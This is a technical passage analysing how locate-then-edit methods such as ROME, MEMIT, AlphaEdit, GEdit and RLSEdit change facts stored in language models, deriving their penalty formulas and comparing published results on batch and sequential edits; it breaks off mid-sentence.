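In their paper on geometry-aware regularisation, from November 2026, Liu and colleagues call s the editability of a key and prove the formula s / (1 + s) for their own method, GEdit. They show that it also holds for three earlier methods, each with its own version of s. Converted to lp and ln, these are:

| Method | Editability s | Usual strength |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | k^T C^-1 k / lp | lp = 15,000 |
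| ROME, with a stabilising constant a | k^T C^-1 k / (a lp) | varies |
| AlphaEdit | k^T P k / ln | ln = 10 |

The matrix P in the last row removes the part of the key that lies in directions the preserved keys use heavily. AlphaEdit confines its changes to the remaining directions, so k^T P k is the squared length of the usable part of the key. As the table shows, a strength of 10 in one method and 15,000 in another can have similar effects because the two numbers divide different quantities. Comparing methods therefore requires matching s, not the printed strengths.

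To see what makes an edit hard, split the key along the eigenvectors u_j of C, the principal directions of ordinary keys. Writing h_j for the mean square of ordinary keys along u_j,

s = sum over j of (u_j^T k)^2 / (lp h_j + ln)

A heavily used direction has a large h_j, so the part of the key along it adds little to s. In the worked example, M is diag(10, 2). A key of (1, 0), along the heavily used direction, has s = 0.1 and attains 9.1% of its residual. A key of (0, 1), which has the same length, has s = 0.5 and attains 33.3%. The first edit is harder because a change along the heavily used direction also changes the outputs for a lot of ordinary text, which the output penalty penalises. The norm penalty applies equally in every direction, so s can never exceed ||k||^2 / ln, which limits how easy an edit can be.

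Liu and colleagues describe heavily used directions as knowledge-dense. This is an interpretation, because C measures how strongly tokens in sampled text activate each direction, and much of that activity may be unrelated to facts.

For MEMIT, a typical value of s can be calculated without running a model. The average of k^T C^-1 k over the keys used to estimate C is tr(C^-1 C), which equals the number of entries in a key. At a strength of 15,000, the average s for ordinary text is therefore 6,400 / 15,000 = 0.43 in GPT-2 XL, 0.96 in Llama 3 8B and 1.09 in GPT-J. A key with the average s would attain 30%, 49% and 52% of its residual, respectively.

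Names of people and places are rarer than ordinary tokens, so their keys should be somewhat easier to edit. Liu and colleagues' results for Llama 3 8B fit this. When they fixed the editability of every CounterFact edit at 1.25, the penalty strengths needed for MEMIT and AlphaEdit averaged roughly the published defaults. An edit with that editability attains 56% of its residual at the edited layer. MEMIT and AlphaEdit normally edit several layers, so the fact may still change even if the edit at one layer is incomplete.

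Liu and colleagues also tested whether editability predicts success. They made 10,000 CounterFact edits in Llama 3 8B and GPT-J at a fixed strength of 15,000 and grouped them by editability. Low-editability edits tended to fail but did little damage to answers about neighbouring subjects, while high-editability edits succeeded more often and did more damage. GEdit therefore sets a separate strength for each edit.

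The extra damage from easy edits may seem odd, since those edits act mainly through directions that ordinary text rarely uses. With the output penalty alone, the average squared disturbance over ordinary keys is

tr(D C D^T) = ||r||^2 s / (lp (1 + s)^2)

For a fixed residual and strength, this peaks at s = 1 and falls for easier edits. But CounterFact's neighbouring prompts are about similar subjects, whose keys probably overlap with the edited key far more than ordinary keys do. The spill-over onto these prompts is a sizeable share of the attained change, and it grows as the edit becomes more complete. An easy edit can therefore have little effect on text in general and still harm the neighbouring prompts.

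### The penalty as a prior

The attained fraction can also be interpreted statistically. *BaRe-Mem* (2026), a paper on agent consultation, proves a general result about linear regression. If the unknown weights have a Gaussian prior and the measurements have independent noise of variance 1, the posterior mean minimises the squared error plus a quadratic penalty whose matrix is the inverse of the prior covariance.

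When this is applied to each row of D separately, M is the inverse covariance of a prior centred on no change. The output penalty then corresponds to assuming that weights change little along heavily used directions, and the norm penalty to assuming that they change little in any direction. Under this prior, s is the variance of the change in one output entry at the key k. The noise variance is 1, so the attained fraction s / (1 + s) is the prior variance of that change divided by the sum of the prior and noise variances. This is the usual factor by which a Bayesian estimate shrinks a noisy measurement.

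The Bayesian interpretation of the penalty is useful mainly for choosing penalties, because it lets us treat each one as a guess about how large a correct change should be. It does not justify any particular strength, because the target values come from gradient descent and nobody has shown that their errors behave like independent noise of variance 1.

### Batches and conflicting edits

Edits solved together affect one another's attained fractions. Let S = K1^T M^-1 K1 be the table of weighted inner products between the edited keys. Multiplying the small form of the update by K1 gives

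D K1 = R (I + S)^-1 S

This has the same shape as s / (1 + s), with a matrix in place of the number. To get back to ordinary numbers, take the singular value decomposition of M^-1/2 K1, the keys after a rescaling that shrinks heavily penalised directions. Each singular value g_i comes with a vector z_i that has one entry per edit, and

D K1 z_i = R z_i × g_i^2 / (1 + g_i^2)

The vector z_i defines a weighted combination of the edits, and the update delivers the fraction g_i^2 / (1 + g_i^2) of that combination's residual. With one edit, g^2 equals s.

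Two edits are enough to show what this means. Suppose that each has s = 9, so that alone it would attain 90%, and that their rescaled keys have a cosine of 0.95. The two combinations are the sum of the edits and their difference:

| Combination | g^2 | Attained fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two edits | 9 × 1.95 = 17.55 | 94.6% |
| Difference between them | 9 × 0.05 = 0.45 | 31.0% |

Near-duplicate keys are a problem only to the extent that their residuals differ. If both edits have the same residual, each achieves 94.6% of it, more than it would alone. If their residuals are opposite, each achieves only 31.0%. If the residuals are unrelated, each key receives about 63% of its own residual and 32% of the other's.

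In the extreme case, all n keys are identical, so the layer gives every fact the same output change. This change is the fraction n s / (1 + n s) of the average residual. Differences between the edits have g = 0, so the layer produces none of them, however weak the penalties are.

This happens in practice because the key comes from the subject, so two facts about one person share it. Dong, Shen and Xia (2025), in *MEMIT-Merge*, built one set of 100 edits that were all about "John Smith" and a matching set in which every subject was different. With the shared subject, MEMIT's success rate dropped sharply at a batch size of only two and was below 50% at ten. The results for the full batch of 100 were:

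| Model | Different subjects | Same subject | Same subject, MEMIT-Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 100% | 30% | 55% |
| GPT-J | 100% | 27% | 51% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99% | 38% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99% | 31% | 67% |

This also occurs when keys are close but not identical. Dong and colleagues built batches whose keys were on average 0, 10 or 25 units apart, and edit success in Qwen2.5 1.5B was lower the closer the keys were. Specificity on the same-subject batches was between 98% and 100%, higher than on the batches that worked. They attribute this to the edits failing and leaving the model almost unchanged.

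Their remedy, MEMIT-Merge, searches for one target value per subject that makes all the new facts about that subject likely at once, so the identical keys no longer have conflicting residuals. *EAMET* (2025) applies a related idea to large batches in general. It traces failures of mass editing to a mismatch between how the keys and the residuals are arranged, and it aligns the two while finding the target values. In terms of the singular values, alignment moves the residuals towards combinations with a large g.

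The number of edits sets a further limit. A key in GPT-2 XL has 6,400 entries, so M^-1/2 K1 has at most 6,400 nonzero singular values. With 10,000 edits in one matrix, the update makes none of the requested change for at least 3,600 independent combinations of edits. In experiments on a single layer, Gupta and colleagues found that MEMIT edited successfully only in batches of up to 1,024 in GPT-2 XL, 256 in Llama 2 7B and 4,096 in GPT-J. These limits are well below the number of entries in a key, presumably because, as edits are added, many singular values become small long before any has to be zero.

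### Vanishing penalties and exact edits

As the common scale c approaches zero, every combination with a nonzero singular value attains its whole residual. The small form with both strengths multiplied by c is

D = R (c I + K1^T M^-1 K1)^-1 K1^T M^-1

If the edited keys are linearly independent, setting c to zero gives

D = R (K1^T M^-1 K1)^-1 K1^T M^-1

With the output penalty alone, this limit is the update used by EMMET, the batched version of ROME. With a single key, it is the ROME update. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu and colleagues reach the same limit by letting the coefficient on the editing error grow without bound. Even as the penalties shrink to zero, they determine which of the many exact edits results. In the worked example, D approaches (1/3, 5/3), whose second entry is still five times its first.

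Exact edits become very large when keys nearly coincide. In the rescaled coordinates, the change for a combination of keys with singular value g is 1 / g times its residual if the edit is exact, and g / (1 + g^2) times its residual if the edit is penalised. The second factor never exceeds one half. If two keys with s = 9 have a cosine of 0.9999, their difference has a g of 0.03. An exact edit multiplies the difference between their residuals by 33, while the penalised edit multiplies it by 0.03 and so barely separates the two facts.

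This is why EMMET needs its stabiliser of 0.1 I. Taking out the factor of 0.1 shows how the stabilised formula becomes a penalised one:

R (K1^T C0^-1 K1 + 0.1 I)^-1 K1^T C0^-1 = R (I + K1^T M^-1 K1)^-1 K1^T M^-1, with M = 0.1 C0

When g comes from C0, EMMET's attained fractions are g^2 / (0.1 + g^2), the same as MEMIT's at a tenth of the preservation strength. Gupta and colleagues observed that the two methods reach the same peak score but that EMMET needs a higher strength to reach it, which they attributed to EMMET's stricter constraint. The identity gives a more specific reason, and it implies that EMMET should peak at ten times the strength at which MEMIT does.

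Because stabilised EMMET doesn't make exact edits, Gupta and colleagues' batch experiments provide little evidence about the effect of exactness. They had expected that exact edits might do less harm to a model's other abilities. On four GLUE tasks, batches of 256 edits with EMMET and MEMIT degraded Llama 2 7B to a similar extent, as the algebra predicts for the stabilised version. They concluded that exactness brings no benefit, perhaps because each key is an average over several contexts and so only approximates the ideal one.

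Their single-edit comparison is a better test, because a single edit involves no near-duplicate keys and ROME's formula needs only a division by one number. They made 1,000 CounterFact edits in one layer of each model, using a more stable implementation of ROME:

| Model | Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 100.0 | 97.9 | 75.3 | 89.6 |
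| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 100.0 | 97.9 | 75.2 | 89.5 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 100.0 | 97.3 | 81.9 | 92.3 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 100.0 | 97.1 | 82.1 | 92.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | ROME | 100.0 | 96.7 | 80.8 | 91.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | MEMIT | 99.6 | 91.7 | 82.8 | 90.9 |

On GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the penalty made almost no difference to the scores. Either MEMIT attained nearly the whole residual, or a partial edit was enough to make the new answer more probable than the old one, which is all this test requires. On Llama 2 7B, MEMIT generalised less well than ROME and was more specific, as one would expect from a smaller attained fraction. The gap almost disappeared when both methods spread the edit over several layers, with generalisation at 98.1% for ROME and 98.0% for MEMIT.

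The methods differ more clearly in how far an edit lowers the probability of the correct answer on prompts it should not affect. For the GEdit paper, Liu and colleagues measured this drop over 10,000 edits, each applied to a fresh copy of the model. On Llama 3 8B, the drop was 5.3 percentage points with ROME, 3.3 with MEMIT and 3.0 with AlphaEdit, although their locality scores were all between 21% and 22%. ROME made the new fact the model's top answer in 99.9% of cases, compared with 96.5% for AlphaEdit.

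## Penalising changed outputs and penalising changed weights

When both penalties shrink towards zero, their ratio still determines which of the many exact edits results. The two penalties push the edit in different directions, as can be seen from the eigenvectors of the second-moment matrix C, because the penalties add along each eigenvector.

### The cost of each input direction

In terms of the unit-length eigenvectors u_j of C and their eigenvalues h_j, which measure how heavily ordinary keys use each direction, the combined penalty is

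lp tr(D C D^T) + ln ||D||^2 = sum over j of (lp h_j + ln) ||D u_j||^2

Changing the matrix along a direction with eigenvalue h therefore incurs a penalty of lp h + ln per unit of squared change. The output penalty contributes lp h, which is large for heavily used directions and close to zero for rarely used ones. The norm penalty contributes ln in every direction. The two contributions are equal at h = ln / lp, and the output penalty is larger when h is above that value.

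For a single edit, the change along each direction is

D u_j = r / (1 + s) × (u_j^T k) / (lp h_j + ln)

With the output penalty alone, the divisor is lp h_j. If ordinary text hardly uses a direction, a small component of the key along it is enough to produce a large weight change there, because the output penalty on that change is close to zero. The norm penalty prevents this by keeping the divisor from falling below ln.

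### Exact edits under each penalty

The worked example uses C = diag(9, 1), a key of (1, 1) and a residual of 2. To compare the directions of the edits without differences in size, we let both penalty weights go to zero at a fixed ratio, so that every edit produces the whole residual. Output drift here means tr(D C D^T), the average squared change in the output over ordinary keys.

| Ratio ln / lp | Weight change D | Squared norm | Output drift |
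|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (output penalty alone) | (0.2, 1.8) | 3.28 | 3.6 |
| 1 | (0.33, 1.67) | 2.89 | 3.78 |
| 10 | (0.73, 1.27) | 2.14 | 6.44 |
| Infinite (norm penalty alone) | (1, 1) | 2 | 10 |

Using only the output penalty gives the smallest drift possible for an exact edit, but the squared norm of the weight change is 64% above the minimum. Using only the norm penalty gives the smallest weight change, but nearly three times the minimum drift.

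When only one penalty is used, changing its strength changes the length of the edit but not its direction, so adjusting the strength of one penalty cannot reproduce the effect of the other.

A small amount of the second penalty, however, adds little drift. Going from a ratio of 0 to 1 raises the drift by 5% and cuts the squared norm by 12%. Compared with using the second penalty alone, a ratio of 10 raises the squared norm by 7% and cuts the drift by 36%. Both increases are small because a smooth function changes little near its minimum.

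Each strength also limits its own quantity. A penalised edit multiplies each combination of residuals by at most one half in the rescaled coordinates, and it follows that

lp tr(D C D^T) + ln ||D||^2 ≤ ||R||^2 / 4

Output drift is therefore at most ||R||^2 / (4 lp), and the squared norm of the weight change is at most ||R||^2 / (4 ln). If ln is zero, the second bound no longer applies, and the weight change can be very large while the measured drift stays small. Wang and colleagues prove separate bounds on the two quantities for a whole stream of edits.

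### Units of measurement and errors in the sample

The output penalty depends only on what the layer computes, whereas the norm penalty also depends on the scale of the individual weights. In Llama models, each entry of the key is the product of two projections of the block's input, one of which has passed through a nonlinearity. For any one entry, we can divide the other projection's weights by ten and multiply the matching column of W by ten without changing any of the model's outputs.

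Doing this to the second entry of the worked example gives k = (1, 0.1), W0 = [2, 10] and C = diag(9, 0.01). The exact edit under the output penalty becomes (0.2, 18). It changes every output as before, so the drift is still 3.6, but its squared norm rises from 3.28 to 324. The edit under the norm penalty becomes (1.98, 0.20), and its drift rises from 10 to 35.3. Under a norm penalty, two models that behave identically would thus receive edits that change their outputs differently.

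That looks like an argument for using the output penalty alone. But the edit of (0.2, 18) is safe only if the second entry's mean square really is 0.01. Suppose that the sample understates it and the true value is 0.1:

| Penalties | Weight change D | Drift if the sample is right | Drift if the true value is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output penalty alone | (0.2, 18) | 3.6 | 32.8 |
| Both, with ln / lp = 0.1 | (1.09, 9.05) | 11.6 | 19.0 |
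| Norm penalty alone | (1.98, 0.20) | 35.3 | 35.3 |

The norm penalty works here as insurance against errors in C. If the true second-moment matrix exceeds C by at most ln / lp in every direction, the worst possible drift is

tr(D C D^T) + (ln / lp) ||D||^2

and lp times this is exactly the combined penalty. The ratio of the strengths can therefore be read as an allowance for what the sample missed.

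Some allowance is sensible, because sampling tends to make the smallest eigenvalues too small. For example, keys in Llama 3 8B have 14,336 entries. If they used every direction equally, the smallest eigenvalue in a sample of 100,000 independent keys would be about 39% of its true value, by the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result about random matrices. With only twice as many keys as entries, it would be about 9%. MEMIT's usual sample has tens of millions of keys, which makes this error small but doesn't account for kinds of text that Wikipedia lacks.

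### Conditioning

The condition number of a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest. It limits how much solving a linear system can magnify relative errors in the inputs. A condition number of 10,000 can cost about four significant digits, and ordinary 32-bit arithmetic has about seven. For the penalty matrix it is

(lp h_max + ln) / (lp h_min + ln)

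In the original example, setting ln = lp lowers it from 9 to 5. In the rescaled example it falls from 900 to 83 with ln / lp = 0.1. The matrix that the update inverts, A, also contains K1 K1^T. This term can raise the largest eigenvalue but cannot lower the smallest, so the condition number of A is at most

1 + (lp h_max + ||K1||^2) / ln

The norm penalty limits the number, which a single unused direction could otherwise make arbitrarily large. The limit still grows with h_max, because the penalty sets a minimum value across directions but doesn't reduce the largest values.

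Rounding errors can also arise before the inversion. Liu and colleagues ran their GEdit experiments on models loaded in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps two to three significant digits. Keys computed in that format already contain errors, which an ill-conditioned system can also magnify.

### How real layers use their directions

To see where the floor matters, one needs the eigenvalues of C in actual models. Liu and colleagues counted how many directions it takes to reach a given share of the total, which is the sum of the eigenvalues. Their counts for the last edited layer of each model are:

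| Model | Entries in a key | 10% of total | 50% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 6,400 | 1 | 629 | 4,154 | 5,047 |
| GPT-J | 16,384 | 1 | 639 | 9,773 | 12,453 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14,336 | 21 | 1,472 | 9,104 | 11,314 |

Use is very uneven among the most used directions. In both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, a single direction accounts for at least a tenth of the sum of the eigenvalues. Use then declines gradually, with no clear boundary between used and unused directions. In Llama 3 8B, the 3,022 least used directions, about a fifth of the total number, still account for 5% of the sum, so their average eigenvalue is about a quarter of the overall mean.

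The counts also give lower bounds on the condition number without a norm penalty: roughly 290 for Llama 3 8B, 2,700 for GPT-2 XL and 7,900 for GPT-J. The true values could be far higher, since the counts show only the average of the lowest eigenvalues and not the smallest one. (Liu and colleagues subtract the mean key when they choose directions for GEdit. If they did so for these counts too, C itself is probably somewhat more concentrated.)

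The floor is an absolute quantity, and shares don't measure absolute size. *FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a few dozen directions in Llama 3 8B have an eigenvalue above 0.01. In Liu and colleagues' work on editability, AlphaEdit has an average strength of about 10 at an editability of 1.25, which implies that the usable part of a key has an average squared length of about 12.5. If ordinary keys are about as long as the keys of edited subjects, dividing 12.5 by the 14,336 directions gives a mean eigenvalue of about 0.0009, which is consistent with only a few dozen being above 0.01.

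This rough estimate combines two papers, but it puts the usual strengths on one scale. At MEMIT's strength of 15,000, the penalty for changing the matrix is about 13 along an average direction and averages about 3 in the least used fifth. Adding a norm penalty of 1 to MEMIT would therefore change the penalty on most directions only modestly. A norm penalty of 10 would nearly double the average penalty and more than quadruple it in the least used fifth. For individual directions with far smaller eigenvalues, even a norm penalty of 1 could make a large difference, but the published counts do not show how many such directions there are.

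### Which penalty MEMIT has

MEMIT as published uses the output penalty and no norm penalty, and both *AlphaEdit* and the GEdit paper write it that way. Some later papers describe it differently. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit* prints MEMIT's update as

D = R K1^T (K1 K1^T + λ I)^-1

which has a norm penalty and no C. It describes λ as a parameter for numerical stability and concludes that MEMIT has no term to protect existing knowledge. Its version of ROME likewise divides by k^T k and leaves out the second-moment matrix. In the worked example, both printed formulas would point the edit along (1, 1), with a drift of 10 at exact fit, whereas the published methods point it along (0.2, 1.8), with a drift of 3.6. The study's own experiments used the official AlphaEdit code, so the slip does not affect them.

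Maksimov and colleagues write an objective that penalises both changed outputs and changed weights, and present its closed-form solution as the basis of ROME and MEMIT. MEMIT achieved its results without the norm penalty on changed weights, so readers who take this description literally will wrongly credit that penalty with them.

### An infinite penalty on chosen directions

Some methods forbid changes along certain directions altogether. This is what the output penalty becomes when its strength on those directions grows without limit.

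Let the columns of Q1 be the chosen directions and the columns of Q2 all the remaining ones, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the others. Add a term β ||D Q1||^2 to the objective J(D). Leaving the matrix unchanged gives a total of ||R||^2, so the minimum cannot be higher than that, and the new term alone cannot exceed it either:

||D Q1||^2 ≤ ||R||^2 / β

As β grows, D Q1 goes to zero. In the limit D produces no output from any chosen direction, which papers express by saying that the change lies in the null space of those directions. Such a D has the form F Q2^T, where F has one column for each remaining direction. Substituting this into the objective leaves

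||F (Q2^T K1) - R||^2 + tr(F (Q2^T M Q2) F^T)

This is the original problem again, with shorter keys and a smaller penalty matrix. Its solution is

D = R K1^T Q2 (Q2^T (K1 K1^T + M) Q2)^-1 Q2^T

Liu and colleagues obtain the same limit for GEdit by inverting the full matrix in blocks. The block for the chosen directions contains β, so its inverse goes to zero in the limit, leaving only the block for the remaining directions. In GEdit, these directions keep a finite output penalty.

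The smaller matrix is also faster to invert. If GEdit excludes the directions that hold 90% of the total in Llama 3 8B, 5,232 directions remain. Inverting a matrix of that size takes about 5% as much computation as inverting the full one.

In the worked example, an infinite penalty on the first direction gives an exact edit of (0, 2), whose squared norm and drift are both 4. The edit with equal finite penalties is better on both measures, with a squared norm of 2.89 and a drift of 3.78. Completely protecting the first direction, which is heavily used, pushes more of the change into the second, and here that adds more drift in the second direction than it prevents in the first. The infinite penalty would also make a key of (1, 0) impossible to edit, whereas finite penalties still allow a partial edit.

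However, drift may not be the right measure of harm. Liu and colleagues tracked the total disturbance to preserved keys over 10,000 edits under GEdit and under HSE, a version of MEMIT adapted to long sequences of edits. At some stages GEdit disturbed the keys more, yet its locality scores were consistently higher. They attribute this to GEdit's complete protection of the most used directions. If they are right, tr(D C D^T) gives too little weight to disturbance in those directions.

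Wang and colleagues point out that letting the whole output penalty go to infinity turns preservation into a hard constraint. The weights can then change only along directions with an eigenvalue of exactly zero. Real layers normally have none, so no change is possible. A null-space method therefore needs a threshold for how much a direction can be used and still count as free.

### AlphaEdit

AlphaEdit makes this decision with a fixed threshold. It proceeds as follows:

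1. Collect preserved keys K0 by running the model on 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, and form the square matrix K0 K0^T. This matrix is much smaller than K0 and has the same null space, because x^T K0 K0^T x is the squared length of K0^T x and is zero only when K0^T x is.
2. Compute its eigenvectors and discard those with an eigenvalue above 0.01.
3. Put the remaining eigenvectors in the columns of Q2 and form the projector P = Q2 Q2^T, which removes a key's components along the discarded directions.
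4. Replace D by D P in the objective, drop the output penalty, and keep a norm penalty.
5. Solve for the change and add it to the edited matrix.

The first three steps depend only on the model, so they need to run only once per model. Yang and colleagues found that these steps took 10.8 hours on one GPU when editing five layers.

The objective in the fourth step is

||D P K1 - R||^2 + ||D P Kp||^2 + ln ||D P||^2

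where Kp contains the keys of earlier edits and is empty for the first batch. Write X = D P for the change that the method actually applies. Setting the gradient to zero, and using the fact that projecting twice is the same as projecting once (P P = P), gives

(X K1 - R) K1^T P + X Kp Kp^T P + ln X = 0

Collecting the terms in X then gives the published solution:

X = R K1^T P (Kp Kp^T P + K1 K1^T P + ln I)^-1

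*AlphaEdit* prints the objective with a norm strength of 1. Yang and colleagues also treat 1 as the published value, while Liu and colleagues give it as 10.

The norm penalty is meant to give stable convergence, but the formula also depends on it. The sum of the other terms in the brackets has rank at most equal to the number of edited keys, so for a normal batch it has no inverse. The paper's proof that the full matrix is invertible treats K1 K1^T P as positive semidefinite, which is not quite right because the product of two symmetric matrices need not be symmetric. The conclusion still holds because K1 K1^T P has the same eigenvalues as the symmetric matrix P K1 K1^T P, and none of them is negative. The same is true of the sum with the earlier edits, and adding ln I makes all the eigenvalues positive.

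One can in fact replace each K K^T P in the brackets by P K K^T P without changing the result. For a first batch, this is the null-space limit with M = ln I: an infinite cost on the discarded directions and a flat cost of ln on the rest. Using the rough eigenvalues for Llama 3 8B, and strengths of 15,000 and 10, the costs compare like this:

| Directions | Approximate eigenvalue | Cost in MEMIT | Cost in AlphaEdit |
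|---|---|---|---|
| The few dozen most used | Above 0.01 | Above 150 | Infinite |
| Average over all directions | 0.0009 | 13 | 10 |
| Average over the least used fifth | 0.0002 | 3 | 10 |

A uniform penalty also improves conditioning, because the penalty matrix has a condition number of exactly 1 on the kept directions and only the edited keys can raise it. For a first batch of 100 edits whose keys have an average squared length of 12.5, the condition number of the symmetric version stays below about 126 at ln = 10.

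### What the threshold lets through

*AlphaEdit* proves that the edit leaves outputs for preserved keys unchanged. The proof assumes that the method discards every direction with a nonzero eigenvalue, and the threshold breaks that assumption. Along each kept direction, ordinary keys can have a mean square of up to 0.01, so the guarantee becomes

tr(X C X^T) ≤ 0.01 ||X||^2

(This reads the threshold as applying to the average over keys. The paper prints a sum, but under that reading a direction would have to have a mean square below 0.0000001 to survive, and nearly all of them would go.)

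The protection thus depends on the size of the change, which the norm penalty controls. The projected update is harmless to preserved facts at any magnitude, as *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* describes it, only if the null space is exact. The inequality and the earlier limit on ||X||^2 together bound the drift by 0.01 ||R||^2 / (4 ln). At ln = 10, this bound is 15 times as high as the corresponding one for MEMIT at a strength of 15,000. Typical drift may well be similar in the two methods, but AlphaEdit has the weaker worst-case bound for a single batch.

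The projector removes very little. Yang and colleagues plotted it for the edited layers of several models and found it close to the identity matrix, with diagonal entries near 1 and the others near 0. By Liu and colleagues' counts, the 21 most used directions of Llama 3 8B account for 10% of the total and the top 375 for 30%, so the few dozen that AlphaEdit discards probably account for little more than a tenth. Most of the layer's activity on ordinary text is therefore in directions that can still be edited. This is consistent with Yang and colleagues' tests, in which switching the projector off made little difference to editing scores.

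A lower threshold would discard more directions. When Yang and colleagues tried this on Llama 3 8B, specificity improved, but efficacy and generalisation fell sharply. They explain that the discarded directions also carry part of the edit, so their method drops the projector and weights the norm penalty separately for each entry of the matrix.

Liu and colleagues had better results with a much wider exclusion. GEdit sets the cut-off by share of the total instead of by an absolute eigenvalue, and at 90% it excludes 9,104 of the 14,336 directions in Llama 3 8B. On CounterFact with GPT-J, efficacy was about ten points higher at 90% than at either 85% or 95%. They also put their wider projector into AlphaEdit and made 10,000 CounterFact edits one at a time. In GPT-J, efficacy rose from 83.7% to 85.4% and locality from 3.6% to 4.2%. In Llama 3 8B, efficacy rose from zero to 77.8% and locality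 from zero to 10.1%.

The two papers' results may differ because of their settings. Yang and colleagues made about 1,000 edits in batches of 100. AlphaEdit's efficacy there was already 99.8%, so a stronger projection could barely improve efficacy but could do a lot of harm. Liu and colleagues changed the model about 10,000 times, and the original method collapsed in Llama 3 8B. A wide exclusion seems worthwhile mainly when the method would otherwise collapse.

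## Edits that arrive in sequence

The effect of 10,000 edits on a model depends on whether they are applied one at a time or in a single batch. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu and colleagues applied CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B one at a time, and both MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after about 2,000. When the same methods applied all 10,000 edits in one batch, the model still gave the new answers and could still classify the sentiment of a sentence. This difference, which the single-batch formula does not explain, arises from what the penalties measure and where the target values come from once earlier edits have changed the model.

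### Two meanings of drift

At the first edit, the current matrix W equals W0, so ||D||^2 measures both the size of the step and the distance from the original weights. From the second edit on, these quantities differ. The step is still D, but the total change from the original weights is E + D, where E = W - W0 is the change accumulated so far.

The choice matters for any norm penalty meant to stop the matrix from growing. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025), another version of the ENCORE paper, gives preventing this growth as the purpose of its penalty.

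Penalising the step gives the formula from the earlier sections, with the residual R measured from the current output. Each step then satisfies ||D||^2 ≤ ||R||^2 / (4 ln), but the sum of the steps has no such limit. If a researcher repeats the edit from the worked example, each application covers 37.5% of the remaining distance to the target of 5, so the output goes from 3 to 3.75, 4.22, 4.51 and 4.69. The total change approaches (1/3, 5/3), the complete edit, which is worse than no edit under the penalties.

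Penalising the distance from W0 changes the objective to

||D K1 - R||^2 + tr((E + D) M (E + D)^T)

Setting the gradient to zero gives (D K1 - R) K1^T + (E + D) M = 0, and therefore

D = (R K1^T - (W - W0) M) (K1 K1^T + M)^-1

The new term, -(W - W0) M, pulls the matrix back towards its original value. Repeating the edit in the worked example now has no effect, because this term exactly cancels the remaining residual.

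Unfortunately, this also removes earlier edits. Adding the accumulated change to both sides gives

W + D = W0 + (V1 - W0 K1) K1^T (K1 K1^T + M)^-1

and W no longer appears on the right. The result is the matrix one would get by applying only the newest edits to the original model. This holds at any penalty strength, as long as the keys and target values are the same.

Penalising both the size of each step and the distance from W0 erodes earlier edits more slowly than penalising the distance alone. If the penalties along some direction are m1 on the step and m2 on the distance, a batch whose keys have no component in that direction leaves a fraction m1 / (m1 + m2) of the earlier change there. When m2 is 1% of m1 + m2, about 37% of the change remains after 100 such batches.

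Earlier edits survive if their keys and targets stay in the objective. Suppose that the worked example's first edit is followed by a second, with key (1, 0) and target 4:

| What the second update minimises | Edited matrix | Output for first key (target 5) | Output for second key (target 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (first edit only) | [2.125, 1.625] | 3.75 | 2.13 |
| New error, plus penalty on the step | [2.295, 1.625] | 3.92 | 2.30 |
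| New error, plus penalty on distance from W0 | [2.182, 1] | 3.18 | 2.18 |
| Both errors, plus penalty on distance from W0 | [2.286, 1.571] | 3.86 | 2.29 |

In the third row, the second weight is back at its original value of 1. The first edit's effect is gone except for the spill-over from the second edit.

### RLSEdit: keeping every edit in the objective

RLSEdit, the method that Wang and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation*, minimises the objective in the last row of the table. After t batches, with keys K_i and targets V_i for batch i, the objective is

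sum over i of ||W K_i - V_i||^2 + lp tr((W - W0) C (W - W0)^T) + ln ||W - W0||^2

In Wang and colleagues' notation, ln = λ^2 and lp = N μ^2. For Llama 3 8B they give λ = 3 and μ = 20,000. Taken literally, these values give ln = 9 and μ^2 = 400 million. Even if the 400 million applied to the average over preserved keys instead of the sum, a typical key would attain only about 0.004% of its residual, and the model would be practically unedited. Since RLSEdit does edit successfully, the code probably uses 20,000, not its square, as the strength on the average, which is close to MEMIT's 15,000. If it treats λ the same way, ln is 3.

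Solving this problem from scratch for every batch would mean storing all past edits. A recursion avoids that. Let

A_t = M + sum over i up to t of K_i K_i^T

The normal equation after t batches is

(W_t - W0) A_t = sum over i up to t of (V_i - W0 K_i) K_i^T

Subtract the same equation for t - 1 batches, and replace A_(t-1) with A_t - K_t K_t^T. The terms in W0 cancel, leaving

W_t = W_(t-1) + R_t K_t^T A_t^-1, where R_t = V_t - W_(t-1) K_t

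The update has no explicit term pulling the weights back towards W0 because W_(t-1) already balances that pull against the errors on past edits. The weights therefore change only in response to errors on the new batch.

The matrix A_t is as large as before, but its inverse can be updated cheaply. Each batch takes four steps:

1. Compute F = A_(t-1)^-1 K_t, which has one column per new edit.
2. Compute H = I + K_t^T F, which has one row and one column per new edit.
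3. Update the weights: W_t = W_(t-1) + R_t H^-1 F^T.
4. Update the inverse: A_t^-1 = A_(t-1)^-1 - F H^-1 F^T.

Step 3 is the small form of the penalised update with A_(t-1) in place of M, so past keys act like additional preserved keys. In the two-edit example, the second residual is 4 - 2.125 = 1.875, F is (3, -1)/32 and H is 35/32. The step is 1.875 × (3, -1)/35 = (0.161, -0.054). Adding it to the matrix from the first edit gives [2.286, 1.571], the same result as solving for both edits at once.

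After each batch, the method can discard the keys and targets and keep only the weights and the inverse, so the roughly d^2 b operations per batch do not increase as edits accumulate. Wang and colleagues contrast this with a direct implementation of AlphaEdit, which factorises a d × d matrix for each batch and may also rebuild its products over all past keys. The measured saving is smaller than one would expect from the operation count. Across two models and three batch sizes, RLSEdit's updates for 10,000 edits ran 1.37 to 1.79 times as fast as AlphaEdit's.

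### How far the matrix can move

Wang and colleagues prove one bound for each penalty. In the present notation, after T batches,

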